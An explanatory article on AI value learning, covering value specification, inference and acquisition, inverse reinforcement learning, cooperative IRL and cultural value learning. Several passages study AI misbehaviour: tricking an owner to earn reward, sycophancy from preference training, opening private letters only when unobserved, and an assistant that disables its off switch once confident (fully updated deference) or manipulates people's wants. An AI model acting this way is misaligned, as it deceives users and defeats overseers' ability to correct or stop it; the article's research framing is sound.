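# Value learning and alignment in AI systems that acquire their goals through training

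## What value learning means, and how a trained system comes to have goals

Value learning is any process by which a machine finds out what people value, or comes to value it too. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people would want them to. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, divides alignment into the technical question of how to give a system values so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative question of which values to choose.

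A household assistant might learn how to behave without being given a list of rules. Suppose its developers trained it on a large body of human writing and on examples of good service, and the family it works for has corrected it for several months. It now leaves a plate on the table until the person has finished eating, keeps the vacuum cleaner off during a serious conversation, and does not open the letters on the desk. It may give weight to privacy in its choices, or it may have learned only that people complain when letters move. Which of these is true, and how the assistant will act in a very different house or when everybody is out, depends largely on how it acquired its goals.

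### Three routes to a goal

Developers can state a system's objective in advance, which is called value specification. For a family's household robot, the objective might be a score that rises with clean floors and falls with noise and, more steeply, with breakages. The robot then looks for whatever scores highest. Developers can also build the robot to infer the goal. Its objective is still fixed, to do what the family values, but it must estimate what that is from the family's words and behaviour. A third option is to let training form the goal. Developers repeatedly adjust the system in response to its outputs, and whatever then steers its choices is its goal, whether or not anyone intended it or could write it out.

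These ideas go back at least to 2015. *Superintelligence 20*, Katja Grace's reading notes from that year on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists hand-coded values, reinforcement learning, and what Bostrom called associative value accretion, in which a machine picks up values from experience roughly as people seem to.

### Why writing the values down was given up

Value specification lost favour because nobody could see how to list everything that people value. This difficulty is usually called complexity of value. *Complexity of value*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, defines it as the claim that an AI that had to act rightly without observing humans any further would need preferences containing so much information that no short program could generate them. The article uses a list from the philosopher William Frankena of things that people seem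 to want for their own sake, which includes health, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, novelty, a good reputation and many other things.

Arbital offers a way to test the objection that these items reduce to one another, for example that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. The test is to look for another means to the same end. A very powerful machine whose only goal was happiness could achieve it without freedom, by producing a vast number of brains fixed at maximum happiness. Anyone who objects to that outcome wants freedom for more than its effect on mood.

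Arbital also claims that value is fragile, so a long list that is nearly complete might not give a nearly good result. A machine given 950 bytes of a correct 1,000-byte description might achieve none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it, because the missing bytes might be the ones requiring that somebody be conscious to enjoy the good life described.

The best-known illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you cannot go in. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that makes a chosen outcome likely by resetting time unless it occurs. The device cannot take instructions in English, so you identify your mother from a photograph and make a reset less probable the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies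 the setting because she is now far from the centre. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each added restriction rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible, because the setting never included what you wanted, which was your mother alive, well and not traumatised. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

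How widely that conclusion applies depends on how strongly the device favours some outcomes over others. It multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the chances that each outcome escapes a reset. In Yudkowsky's example, a 99 per cent chance of reset on heads and 1 per cent on tails turns even odds into 99 to 1 for tails. Suppose that firefighters had one chance in ten of carrying your mother out, and that the explosion had one in a million. The rescue remains the likelier result unless the setting favours the explosion over it by more than 100,000 to one. The story is therefore a warning about powerful search with an incomplete goal, more than about incomplete goals in general. But powerful search is what people hoped to get from very capable machines. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, makes the same point about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any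 person. Such a machine is useful because it can find plans that its programmers never imagined, and the same ability produces the harmful plans.

Soares also works through a proposal that somebody actually made. Bill Hibbard suggested in 2001 that developers train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, and then have a more intelligent system act so as to bring about many happy people, as judged by the recogniser. Soares objects that the cheapest way to a high count is a great number of small animatronic figures that trigger it. Hibbard's goal covers how many smiling things there are and leaves out their size and moral worth, so a machine that maximises the count will push size and worth to whatever extremes help. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

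Even a complete list of rules would go out of date. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, recalls that American law once gave landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946 because otherwise every long flight would have involved repeated trespassing. Seeing that landowners lost little by this change requires understanding why people cared about owning land, which a machine that had only the written rule would not understand.

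Not everyone accepts that value is complex. Grace notes in *Superintelligence 20* that the philosopher Toby Ord tied the thesis to moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think, and urged less confidence in the thesis because most academic philosophers reject anti-realism. If moral facts exist, they might be as compact as the laws of physics, but nobody has produced a compact version that a developer could use. In any case, complexity is an argument only against writing values by hand. As Soares points out, nobody can write a formal criterion for a cat in a video either, yet trained systems recognise cats.

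### One phrase for two processes

"Value learning" has covered two processes that succeed and fail in different ways.

Value inference is the estimation of human values from evidence such as behaviour, for a system already built to act on the estimate. The LessWrong wiki entry *Value Learning* uses "value learning" in this sense and traces it to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Dewey's agent starts with a set of possible utility functions, which are rules that give every outcome a number, and assigns each function a probability. It updates the probabilities as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the household assistant thinks it 80 per cent likely that the family wants the desk tidied, in which case tidying scores 1, and 20 per cent likely that they want it left alone, in which case tidying scores −10. The average for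 tidying is 0.8 minus 2, or −1.2, so the assistant leaves the desk alone. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, is one way to get such estimates.

Grace distinguishes this design from plain reward in *Superintelligence 21* (2015). If an owner calls some of a machine's actions "friendly", a machine that learns to seek the word gains by tricking the owner into using it. A value learner of Dewey's kind treats the word as evidence of something else, and tricking the owner only makes that evidence less reliable. The protection comes from the designers, who built in the assumption that the word is evidence.

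Value acquisition is the process by which training forms the values that guide a system's own choices. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies agents that acquire new values this way, and notes in a footnote that people often call this process value learning too. An agent's current values affect how willing it is to adopt different ones, and Armstrong worries that it may manipulate the process if it can. This worry makes sense only for value acquisition, and not for Dewey's agent, which revises an estimate but never changes its final aim.

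Sotala states the value learning problem as building AI systems that first learn human values and then act in accordance with them. In inference, the designers settle that the system will act on the values it learns before it learns anything. Nobody has settled this in acquisition, so a system that has clearly learned human values may or may not act in accordance with them.

### What each stage of training changes

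Today's AI assistants acquire their goals mainly through training, in several stages. Each assistant is built on a neural network, whose weights are numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Training changes these weights, whereas instructions typed in afterwards change only the network's input.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights when its predictions are wrong, using text that includes much of the internet. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this process runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody marks which passages show admirable conduct, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to evidence that the choice of pretraining data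 greatly affects a system's propensities as well as its abilities.

All later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on prompts paired with example answers, which adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. Preference optimisation also adjusts the weights, using two responses to the same prompt, one of which is marked as better. The common version, direct preference optimisation, trains directly on these pairs and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, does not need the separate scoring model that older methods required.

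Training can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody asked for. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often a small open model, OLMo 3, agreed sycophantically with its users after each stage of training. The rate more than doubled after preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. In 125,000 of the pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a much smaller one the rejected answer. Training on those pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs that another AI model had judged. This is one family of small models, and a habit of agreeing is not yet a value. Still, the developers had only marked some answers as better than others, and this also changed how the model treated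 its users.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm changes the weights so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human judgments or, increasingly for mathematics and code, from a fixed rule that checks the answer. The order of the training stages varies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model, describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, but it also reports trying reinforcement learning straight after pretraining.

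A prompt does not change a model's weights. If the family types "no vacuuming before nine", the assistant may obey for as long as the sentence stays in its input, but the instruction is gone once somebody deletes it. A scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a loop in which to act, does not change the weights either, though it can turn a model that answers questions into one that carries out a week's housekeeping.

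Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that a pretrained model, before any further training, will already serve as a rudimentary assistant if its input is written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, holds that post-training mostly refines a character the model could already play.

Written values are now also used in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes two ways to guide a model, clear rules and cultivated judgment. Anthropic generally favours judgment because it adapts to new situations, but concedes that judgment makes conduct somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. During training, Fortune (2026) reported, the model uses the document's principles to criticise and revise its own answers. The constitution thus helps to produce the material that changes the weights, and what the weights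 then contain has to be found by experiment. This differs from value specification as in the Outcome Pump, which maximised exactly what its owner had entered.

### Representing a value and holding it

A system represents a value when it can predict or state what people would judge good or bad. It holds a value when that value guides its own choices, even when nobody is checking and there is no reward.

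The letters on the desk can be used to test whether an assistant holds the value of privacy or only represents it. A tester first asks the assistant, in many wordings, whether a helper should read the family's post. If it reliably answers no, it represents the value. The tester then gives it a job that would go faster if it opened a letter, such as finding out which day the plumber is coming, and runs the job many times. In some runs the assistant has good reason to believe that the family will see a record of everything it does, and in the others that no record exists. Nothing it does in any run affects its training. If it reliably answers no but opens the letters only when it has good reason to believe there is no record, it represents privacy without holding it.

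An assistant that leaves the envelopes shut in both the recorded and unrecorded runs has passed the test, but this does not establish that it respects privacy in general. It may have detected that the unrecorded runs were a test. It may also have learned a habit about envelopes that does not extend to a diary or a medical file, so the experimenter should vary the private item as well as whether the run is recorded.

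Writers on alignment disagree about how much this distinction matters. In a reply to Bostrom that Grace reprints in *Superintelligence 20*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis found it hard to see any technical difficulty in getting an AI that understands human morality to follow it. Soares holds that the builder must take a further step to make the machine pursue what it understands. In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* insisting that the essay had always been about a machine's goals, not its ability to predict.

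Advocates of value inference would settle this question by designing a machine whose only fixed aim is to serve human values, while treating those values as something it still has to learn. Others, including Matthew Barnett in an October 2023 essay, argue that systems trained on human culture already judge good and bad outcomes well enough to make alignment simpler than earlier writers expected. Yudkowsky, Soares and others reply that a machine can know human values thoroughly and still pursue something else.

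## Inferring human values from behaviour

A machine that aims only to serve human values, but does not yet know what they are, has a reason to find out, even if no programmer has written a rule telling it to ask. This is the main attraction of value inference, and it follows from the design Dewey (2011) proposed in *Learning what to value*. The household assistant, reasoning as Dewey's agent does, was 80 per cent sure that the family wanted the desk tidied but left it alone, because tidying averaged −1.2. Suppose it can also ask, with a penalty of 0.1 for interrupting dinner. Four times in five the answer is yes, and it tidies the desk and scores 1. Otherwise it leaves the desk alone and scores 0. Asking therefore averages 0.8 minus 0.1, or 0.7, which is better than either tidying without asking or doing nothing.

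Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* considers machines that learn what to value from labelled examples. Soares would like such a machine to identify questions that its examples leave open and ask its operators about them. For instance, Hibbard's pictures of happy people would not have shown whether a small animatronic figure with a smile counts as a happy person, so the machine would ask before building such figures.

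The computer scientist Stuart Russell condensed the approach into three principles, and *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) gives an early wording of them. A machine's only purpose must be to realise human values as fully as possible, which rules out even self-protection as a goal of its own. It must start out uncertain what those values are, and it may never become certain. It must be able to learn about them from people's choices.

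Sarma and Hay also argue that the method should improve as machines become more skilled, because inferring people's values from their behaviour is itself a skill. A machine better at it than its programmers would arrive at a better account of human values than they could have written. Greater skill only made the Outcome Pump more dangerous. Sarma and Hay imagine two friends who cannot agree on dinner because one wants Indian food and the other Italian. If the first really wants spice and the second noodles, a Thai restaurant suits both. A good enough observer might find many such solutions to what people see only as conflicts of values.

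### From choices to values

The usual method for inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns numbers to situations or actions, and searches for the behaviour that produces the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. This requires a record of what someone did, a set of candidate reward functions with a prior probability for each, and a model of how people choose.

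If the model assumed that people always pick the best action, a single slip would rule out the correct candidate. A common alternative, softmax or Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes but makes expensive ones rarer than cheap ones. In situation *s*, a person with reward function *R* takes action *a* with probability

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action *b* that the person could take. Q(s, a) is the total reward, by the standard of *R*, that the person can expect after taking *a*. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option: at zero the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfection. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of each candidate after a record *D* of choices:

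P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R).

Suppose the assistant sees one of the parents, vacuum cleaner in hand, walk in on a serious conversation. It considers two hypotheses about what the parent values. Under "quiet first", waiting is worth 2 and vacuuming 0. Under "clean first", waiting is worth 0 and vacuuming 1. Each hypothesis starts at 50 per cent, and β is 1. The parent waits. The probability of that choice was e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88, under "quiet first" and 1 / (1 + e), or 0.27, under "clean first". The posterior for "quiet first" is therefore 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), about 77 per cent. If the parent waits again the next day, the posterior rises to 91 per cent.

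On the third day the parent vacuums during a conversation. With β at 1, the assistant lowers its estimate that the parent values quiet to 64 per cent. If it had assumed a more reliable parent, with β at 3, its estimate would have fallen from 99.8 per cent after two days to 53 per cent after three, because a reliable person who valued quiet would almost never vacuum during a conversation. The same three days of behaviour support different conclusions about the family's values, depending on how reliable the assistant takes the parent to be.

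### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from people's behaviour and then having a robot act on it. First, a robot that watches people in the morning will learn to want coffee for itself, which is not what its designers intend. They can easily fix this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, so that what it learns only makes it better at pursuing that objective. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human is an expert performing a task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would act quite differently, stopping to show where the spare beans are and what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

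Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot. It consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the world changes, a discount on later rewards, and a reward function with an unknown parameter θ. Before play begins, θ is drawn at random. The human sees it, while the robot has only a prior over its possible values. At each step, both players see the state, act, and receive the same reward. The robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it, though neither learning nor teaching is a separate goal.

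In one worked example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot knows that this human makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and one third, and uses the average, one sixth. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average, while the mixed batch is worth 50, so the robot makes staples.

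Suppose θ is 0.49, so each staple is worth 0.51. A human who considers only the present turn makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each product, worth 1. But the robot would then infer that staples are much more valuable and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, instead of 50 of each, worth 50. The human does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each. The two choices lead to equal totals over both turns when 92 × (1 − θ) = 51, or θ = 41/92, so in the best joint strategy the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. An observer who assumed that the human was maximising value in the present turn alone would conclude from this choice that the human valued the two products exactly equally.

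Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human steering a robot round a grid before the robot had to act alone. They tested two kinds of route, with 500 random reward functions in each condition. An expert's route went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, while the other route was chosen to inform the robot. The informative route gave the robot a better estimate of the reward function and better results on every measure.

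The best joint strategy requires the two players to coordinate perfectly in advance, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can program people to do so. A robot may assume that a person is teaching it when they are just doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the two possible mismatches and proves that a robot that takes behaviour literally, paired with a human who is teaching, does better than a robot that assumes it is being taught, paired with a human who is not teaching. The result favours the simpler, literal robot when its designers are unsure how people will behave.

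### An experiment with two cultural groups

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *Culturally-attuned AI* whether a machine could learn a community's values by observing it, as they suggest children do. An earlier version is *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023).

In one experiment, 300 adults in the United States (190 identified as White and 110 as Latino) played a simplified version of the cooking video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. Each soup takes three onions. The chef on the right has to walk much further to fetch them, but the chef on the left can pass one across on a shared counter. Helping takes time, so the helper makes less soup. A program always controlled the other chef, but the players did not know this. In the first round, the human had the easier side, and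 the program called for help whenever its chef passed the counter empty-handed.

Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White players 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21). The difference was statistically significant, but it was roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation, and the groups overlapped heavily. The groups also differed in gender, with women making up 78 per cent of the White players and 52 per cent of the Latino players. Oliveira and colleagues name gender and political leaning as further influences on sharing. Recent treatment also affected how much players shared. In the second round the players had the hard side, and half of them played with a program that gave them onions. Those players shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others' sharing hardly changed.

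From the first round, the researchers took 2,958 episodes in which a player picked up an onion and put it down, 476 of them on the shared counter. The reward function was a small neural network whose input was 18 numbers describing the kitchen, such as the chef's position and whether the other chef had an onion. The algorithm trained an agent to maximise the current reward function, compared the states visited by the agent and the humans, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. Repeating this for each group gave two reward functions. Both gave high reward to onions in the chef's own pot. With that reward scaled to 1, the reward for the other chef having an onion was 0.27 in the function learned from Latino players and 0.08 in the one learned from White players.

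To see whether these values would transfer, Oliveira and colleagues moved the agents into six rearranged kitchens without further training. The agent trained on Latino players showed the stronger preference for sharing in all six. The researchers then designed a money problem in which an agent begins with 5 units and a poorer neighbour with 2. Both have expenses at every step, and the agent receives the larger salary. At each of 100 steps, the agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. The "Latino" agent donated more often than the "White" one, and both tended to give more when they had plenty and the neighbour had run out.

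The kitchen results are better evidence of transfer than the donation results. For the donation task, Oliveira and colleagues replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" by hand and kept the reward values of 0.27 and 0.08. An agent that gets more than three times as much reward when the other agent has the resource will naturally give more. Nobody tested whether Latino and White people differ in the same way when they donate money, and Oliveira and colleagues say that a mismatch would mean the agents were culturally misaligned. They also point out that players received a flat fee, so sharing an onion cost them no money. In the University of Washington (2025) announcement, co-author Rajesh Rao said that he expected the method to scale with more data and that a company might fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there.

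The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to obtain a reward function, then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train agents to act on it. These agents shared onions themselves, rather than inferring what Latino or White players value in order to serve them, as Hadfield-Menell's robot would.

### Values and mistakes in the same behaviour

The assistant's estimate of the family's values depended on an assumption about the parent's competence. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what behaviour reveals without any such assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. An observer sees only the policy, and many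 pairs of planner and reward function produce the same one. Three of these pairs are plainly absurd:

- The planner ignores reward and always produces the observed behaviour, and the reward function is zero everywhere. This person wants nothing.
- The planner takes whichever action pays most at that moment, and the reward function pays 1 for each thing the person in fact does and 0 for anything else. This person is perfectly rational and meant every mistake.
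- The planner takes whichever action pays least, and the reward function pays −1 for each thing the person does and 0 for anything else. This person hates everything they do and unfailingly does it.

Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any sensible account gives another account that predicts the same behaviour. The parent who waits outside the door may value quiet and act accordingly, or may detest quiet and reliably act against that preference. Further observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. An error could also be serious, because whatever the machine does, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

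Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the pair, and find that preferring the simpler pair does not help. Given the policy, any of the three absurd pairs takes only a few more lines of code, so in a reasonable programming language they are among the simplest available. Reversing a sensible pair also adds very little code. The sensible pair itself is probably long, because it has to record how strongly each bias acts and when. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to state by how much, for which goods and for which people. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the absurd and reversed pairs, but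 the claim that the sensible pair is long is a conjecture supported by examples.

Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they have slipped up, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. Even the modest assumption that people are somewhat more likely to do what serves their ends than what defeats them rules out the reversed parent. Softmax rationality with a positive β makes this assumption. Other assumptions concern the values themselves. Sarma and Hay would start the machine off with motives that all mammals share, such as attachment and play, and let it learn the rest. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues fix in advance which values matter in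 a setting, then learn from demonstrations what each value means there and how much weight each agent gives it. They tested this on simulated firefighters and drivers. They know of no proposal that solves Soares's problem as a whole.

Another possibility is to examine the person's internal reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. She makes the same call in both cases, but an observer could distinguish them from her reasoning if the observer could tell which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob. Reading a human brain like this is still far off.

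Value inference always relies on assumptions in practice, so the theorem does not show that it fails. It shows that behaviour alone cannot confirm those assumptions. Some of them are certainly wrong, because people err in systematic ways that softmax treats as random noise. For example, if a parent always puts off opening the post, the assistant will infer that the parent prefers to leave letters unopened.

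### Means mistaken for ends

Even a perfectly rational person's choices can mislead an observer who does not know the reasons for them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables often if she enjoys them more, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

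Common methods of learning a reward function do not separate the reward for being in a state from that state's future prospects. A person sees two short stretches of behaviour and says which is better, and the function is fitted on the assumption that the person compared only the rewards within each stretch. But people also consider where each stretch leads. Marklund and colleagues show that when they do, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting point, with unlimited data, the learned function gives each state its full future prospects, up to a constant, instead of the reward for being there. Longer stretches produce a mixture of the two.

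Such a mixture can be harmful, even though it rewards an agent for making progress. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with an example of three states: a common state worth 0, an instrumental goal worth −1, and a terminal goal worth a large number *M*. In each of the first two states, the agent can stay or move. Moving out of the common state rarely succeeds. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, after which the agent returns to the common state.

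If *M* is 100 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred, an agent that always moves spends about 100 steps in the common state, then receives −1 at the instrumental goal and 100 at the terminal goal, an average of 0.97 a step. A learned reward might be correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is 5 instead of −1. Under this reward, the full circuit yields 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 a step, so the agent stays there for good. Its true average is then −1, the lowest possible in this world, because the learned reward gave a small bonus to a state that people value only for where it leads.

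The theorem covers only this small world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the greatest rewards are hard to revisit and it is easy to remain in a valuable but unrewarding stage. They admit their formal definition of mixing means with ends is probably too strict for real settings, and leave a general result to later work.

### When a value learner stops deferring

Advocates of value inference hope that a machine's uncertainty about what people want will also keep people in control of it. Suppose the household assistant is 60 per cent sure that the family would like the kitchen rearranged. The change is worth 10 if they would and −10 if they would not, so going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the assistant first gives the family the chance to switch it off, and they always decide correctly, it gets 10 in 60 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 6. It therefore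 does better by leaving the off switch working. Waiting is still better if the family decides wrongly one time in ten, because the average is then 5.

After a year of watching, the assistant is 95 per cent sure that its plan is good, though its aim and the family's reliability have not changed. Going ahead now yields 9 on average, whereas waiting for a decision from a family that errs one time in ten yields 8.5. The assistant therefore does better by making sure nobody can stop it.

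Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The assistant deferred because it expected to learn from the family's reaction. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from them, any doubts it still has about their values give it no reason to obey, and it acts on the average of the possibilities that remain. This matters more if the family's real values were never among the candidates, because the assistant will still settle on whichever candidates fit best and may attribute the family's protests to human error.

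Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue in an appendix that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from them, because an irrational person misses out on some of what they want. The robot might also manipulate the person into having new wants that are extremely easy to satisfy. If it assigns even a small probability to these being the person's real wants, the expected gain from satisfying them may outweigh the loss as measured by the person's original wants.

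Defenders of the approach can reply that people will have more to teach a machine for a long time, especially if their own values keep changing. Russell's wording also allows that the machine may never be certain. That probably delays the problem, but the machine's obedience would still depend on its estimate of how much people have left to teach it, and that estimate can be wrong in the same ways as its estimate of their values.

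### The link that inference takes for granted

All these difficulties concern a machine that acts on its best estimate of human values. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, asks how any system could learn its final values, since comparing them seems to require some further standard. For Dewey's agent, the designers provide that standard by writing the rule that assigns probabilities to candidate values. They also write the instruction to act on the result, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do for their robot.

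Developers of current AI assistants use something close to value inference when they fit a reward model to human comparisons, with much the same method that Marklund and colleagues criticise. But the assistant is a different network, so fitting the reward model does not settle how far its scores explain the values the assistant ends up with. The finished network contains no line of code directing it to find out what people value and act on that. Even with a perfect reward model, it would remain unclear whether the assistant had come to care about what the model measured or had only learned habits that scored well.

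Developers could train a household assistant to behave like a value learner by rewarding it for asking before it tidies the desk and for stopping when told. But this training might not give it the aim of serving the family's values, and even if it did, the assistant might not keep that aim in a new house. If Barnett is right about how much systems already learn from human culture, estimating human values may be the easier part of the problem. The system would still need a motive to act on its estimate, and Dewey and Russell assumed that its designers would build that motive in.

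## The case that values learned from human culture make alignment simpler

Most children come to care about much of what the people around them care about, without being instructed to find out what people value and act on it. Some writers on alignment think a machine could acquire its motives in a similar way, which would leave its designers much less to build in by hand than Dewey and Russell supposed. These writers disagree about whether the part of a human upbringing that matters is the daily corrections or the language and culture a child absorbs, much of which a language model absorbs too.

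### Teaching a machine as people teach children

The researcher Chris van Merwijk introduced the term "natural value learning". He defines value learning as a process in which machines come both to know and to value what people consider good and bad. The process is natural to the extent that people play the same part in it as they do when they socialise children, or adults who never learned to live with others. Someone who knew nothing about machine learning could take part in a natural process using their habits from raising children, but in an unnatural one those habits would mislead them and they would have to adapt to the machine.

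Van Merwijk describes three imaginary projects in order of increasing naturalness. In the least natural, developers have somehow given a superintelligent machine the goal of learning and serving human values. It scans the internet, models how human minds vary, predicts what humanity would want if people were smarter, and carries that out. In the next, a laboratory trains many agents in simulation while thousands of hired people score examples. Other AI systems invent strange situations to expose the agents' mistakes, and the raters also score descriptions of the agents' reasoning. In the most natural project, companies sell household robots and software assistants that already understand language and everyday physics. These machines start out cautious and know little about manners, and their owners correct them in daily life. As people come to trust them with more decisions, the corrections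 cover more general matters.

He cares about naturalness because a method that makes people express what is good in an unfamiliar way may lose information on the way to the training signal. Human brains hold this information in a form that nobody understands well, but people already have ways of passing it to one another that work fairly well. For example, a rater who picks the better of two transcripts supplies at most one bit. A parent who tells the household assistant "not now, she's upset" also supplies a reason, at the moment when it applies, and an assistant that understands the sentence can use the reason again elsewhere. Preference optimisation, as developers now practise it, is much closer to the hired rater's choice than to the parent's remark.

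Van Merwijk doesn't consider any of the three projects realistic or a solution to AI safety, and he wrote them slightly comically, using the word "somehow" in place of explaining the hard steps. He would be more wary of unnatural methods but doesn't rule them out, and he offers no argument that natural ones are more reliable. He also accepts that AI systems may generalise so differently from people that the same corrections would teach them something else, and he thinks this may be the main reason to set the idea aside.

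One reader objected that ordinary upbringing produces many terrible people, and nobody the reader would trust with the powers of an advanced AI. Van Merwijk replied that human brains are still the only source of information about what is good, so developers have to extract it from them somehow. This is a fair answer about the source of the information, but it leaves open whether a machine raised like a person would be safe. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, suggested that the hard part was making a machine want to follow its teachers' norms. Van Merwijk agreed that the problem would already be solved if a machine had that motive.

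### Values stored in language

*Computational anatomy of human values* (Millidge, 2023) proposes a different account, in which human values are mainly verbal concepts that people learn from their culture, much as a language model learns concepts from text. Millidge warns that the account goes well beyond what neuroscience has established and is almost certainly wrong in many respects.

On this account, most of the human cortex learns by predicting sensory input, and its language areas learn by predicting words. This produces a model of the world in which related concepts lie close together, as "fair" and "deserved" might. The basal ganglia, which are deeper in the brain, learn by reinforcement from innate rewards such as food and water. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, learns to direct long sequences of thought. Millidge compares it to a controller that has learned to prompt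 a language model through a task too long for a single prompt.

He argues that culture has so much influence because innate rewards leave so much undecided. Hunger drives a starving person to find food, but someone who is fed and housed seldom gets such clear direction and still has to choose how to spend the day, so the brain takes goals from its model of the world. A person might, for example, spend ten years protecting a wetland, although no innate drive concerns wetlands. That person learned about conservation through language, came to associate it with good things, and now makes plans based on it.

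Millidge points out that people often do not know what they want, hold values that contradict one another, and sometimes change their values after having a conversation or reading a book. An agent that maximised a fixed utility function would do none of this. These observations are better evidence against treating people as maximisers than for his alternative, since other theories of the mind can also explain such changes in values.

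A forum reply to the alignment researcher Alex Turner applies the idea to machines. The reply is very probably Millidge's, since it makes the same case in nearly the same words. Turner was responding to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He favours shard theory, which holds that reward builds up many separate motives that each apply in particular situations. The reply accepts much of this, but adds that values come from a long social process, shaped by innate drives and by what large groups need to hold together, and that people learn them mostly through language. A language model trained on human writing would therefore already have encoded them. Developers could ask the model to judge possible actions by this verbal knowledge, and use its judgments as reward until good conduct became a habit.

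Language would also ease one difficulty with inferring values from behaviour. An assistant that assumed a parent preferred to leave letters unopened could learn otherwise from the parent's complaints about the growing pile. The reply to Turner claims that what people say about values reflects their ideals much better than their actions do. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because trusting words over actions is a normative assumption. People also write to flatter others and excuse themselves, but they make this assumption about one another all the time.

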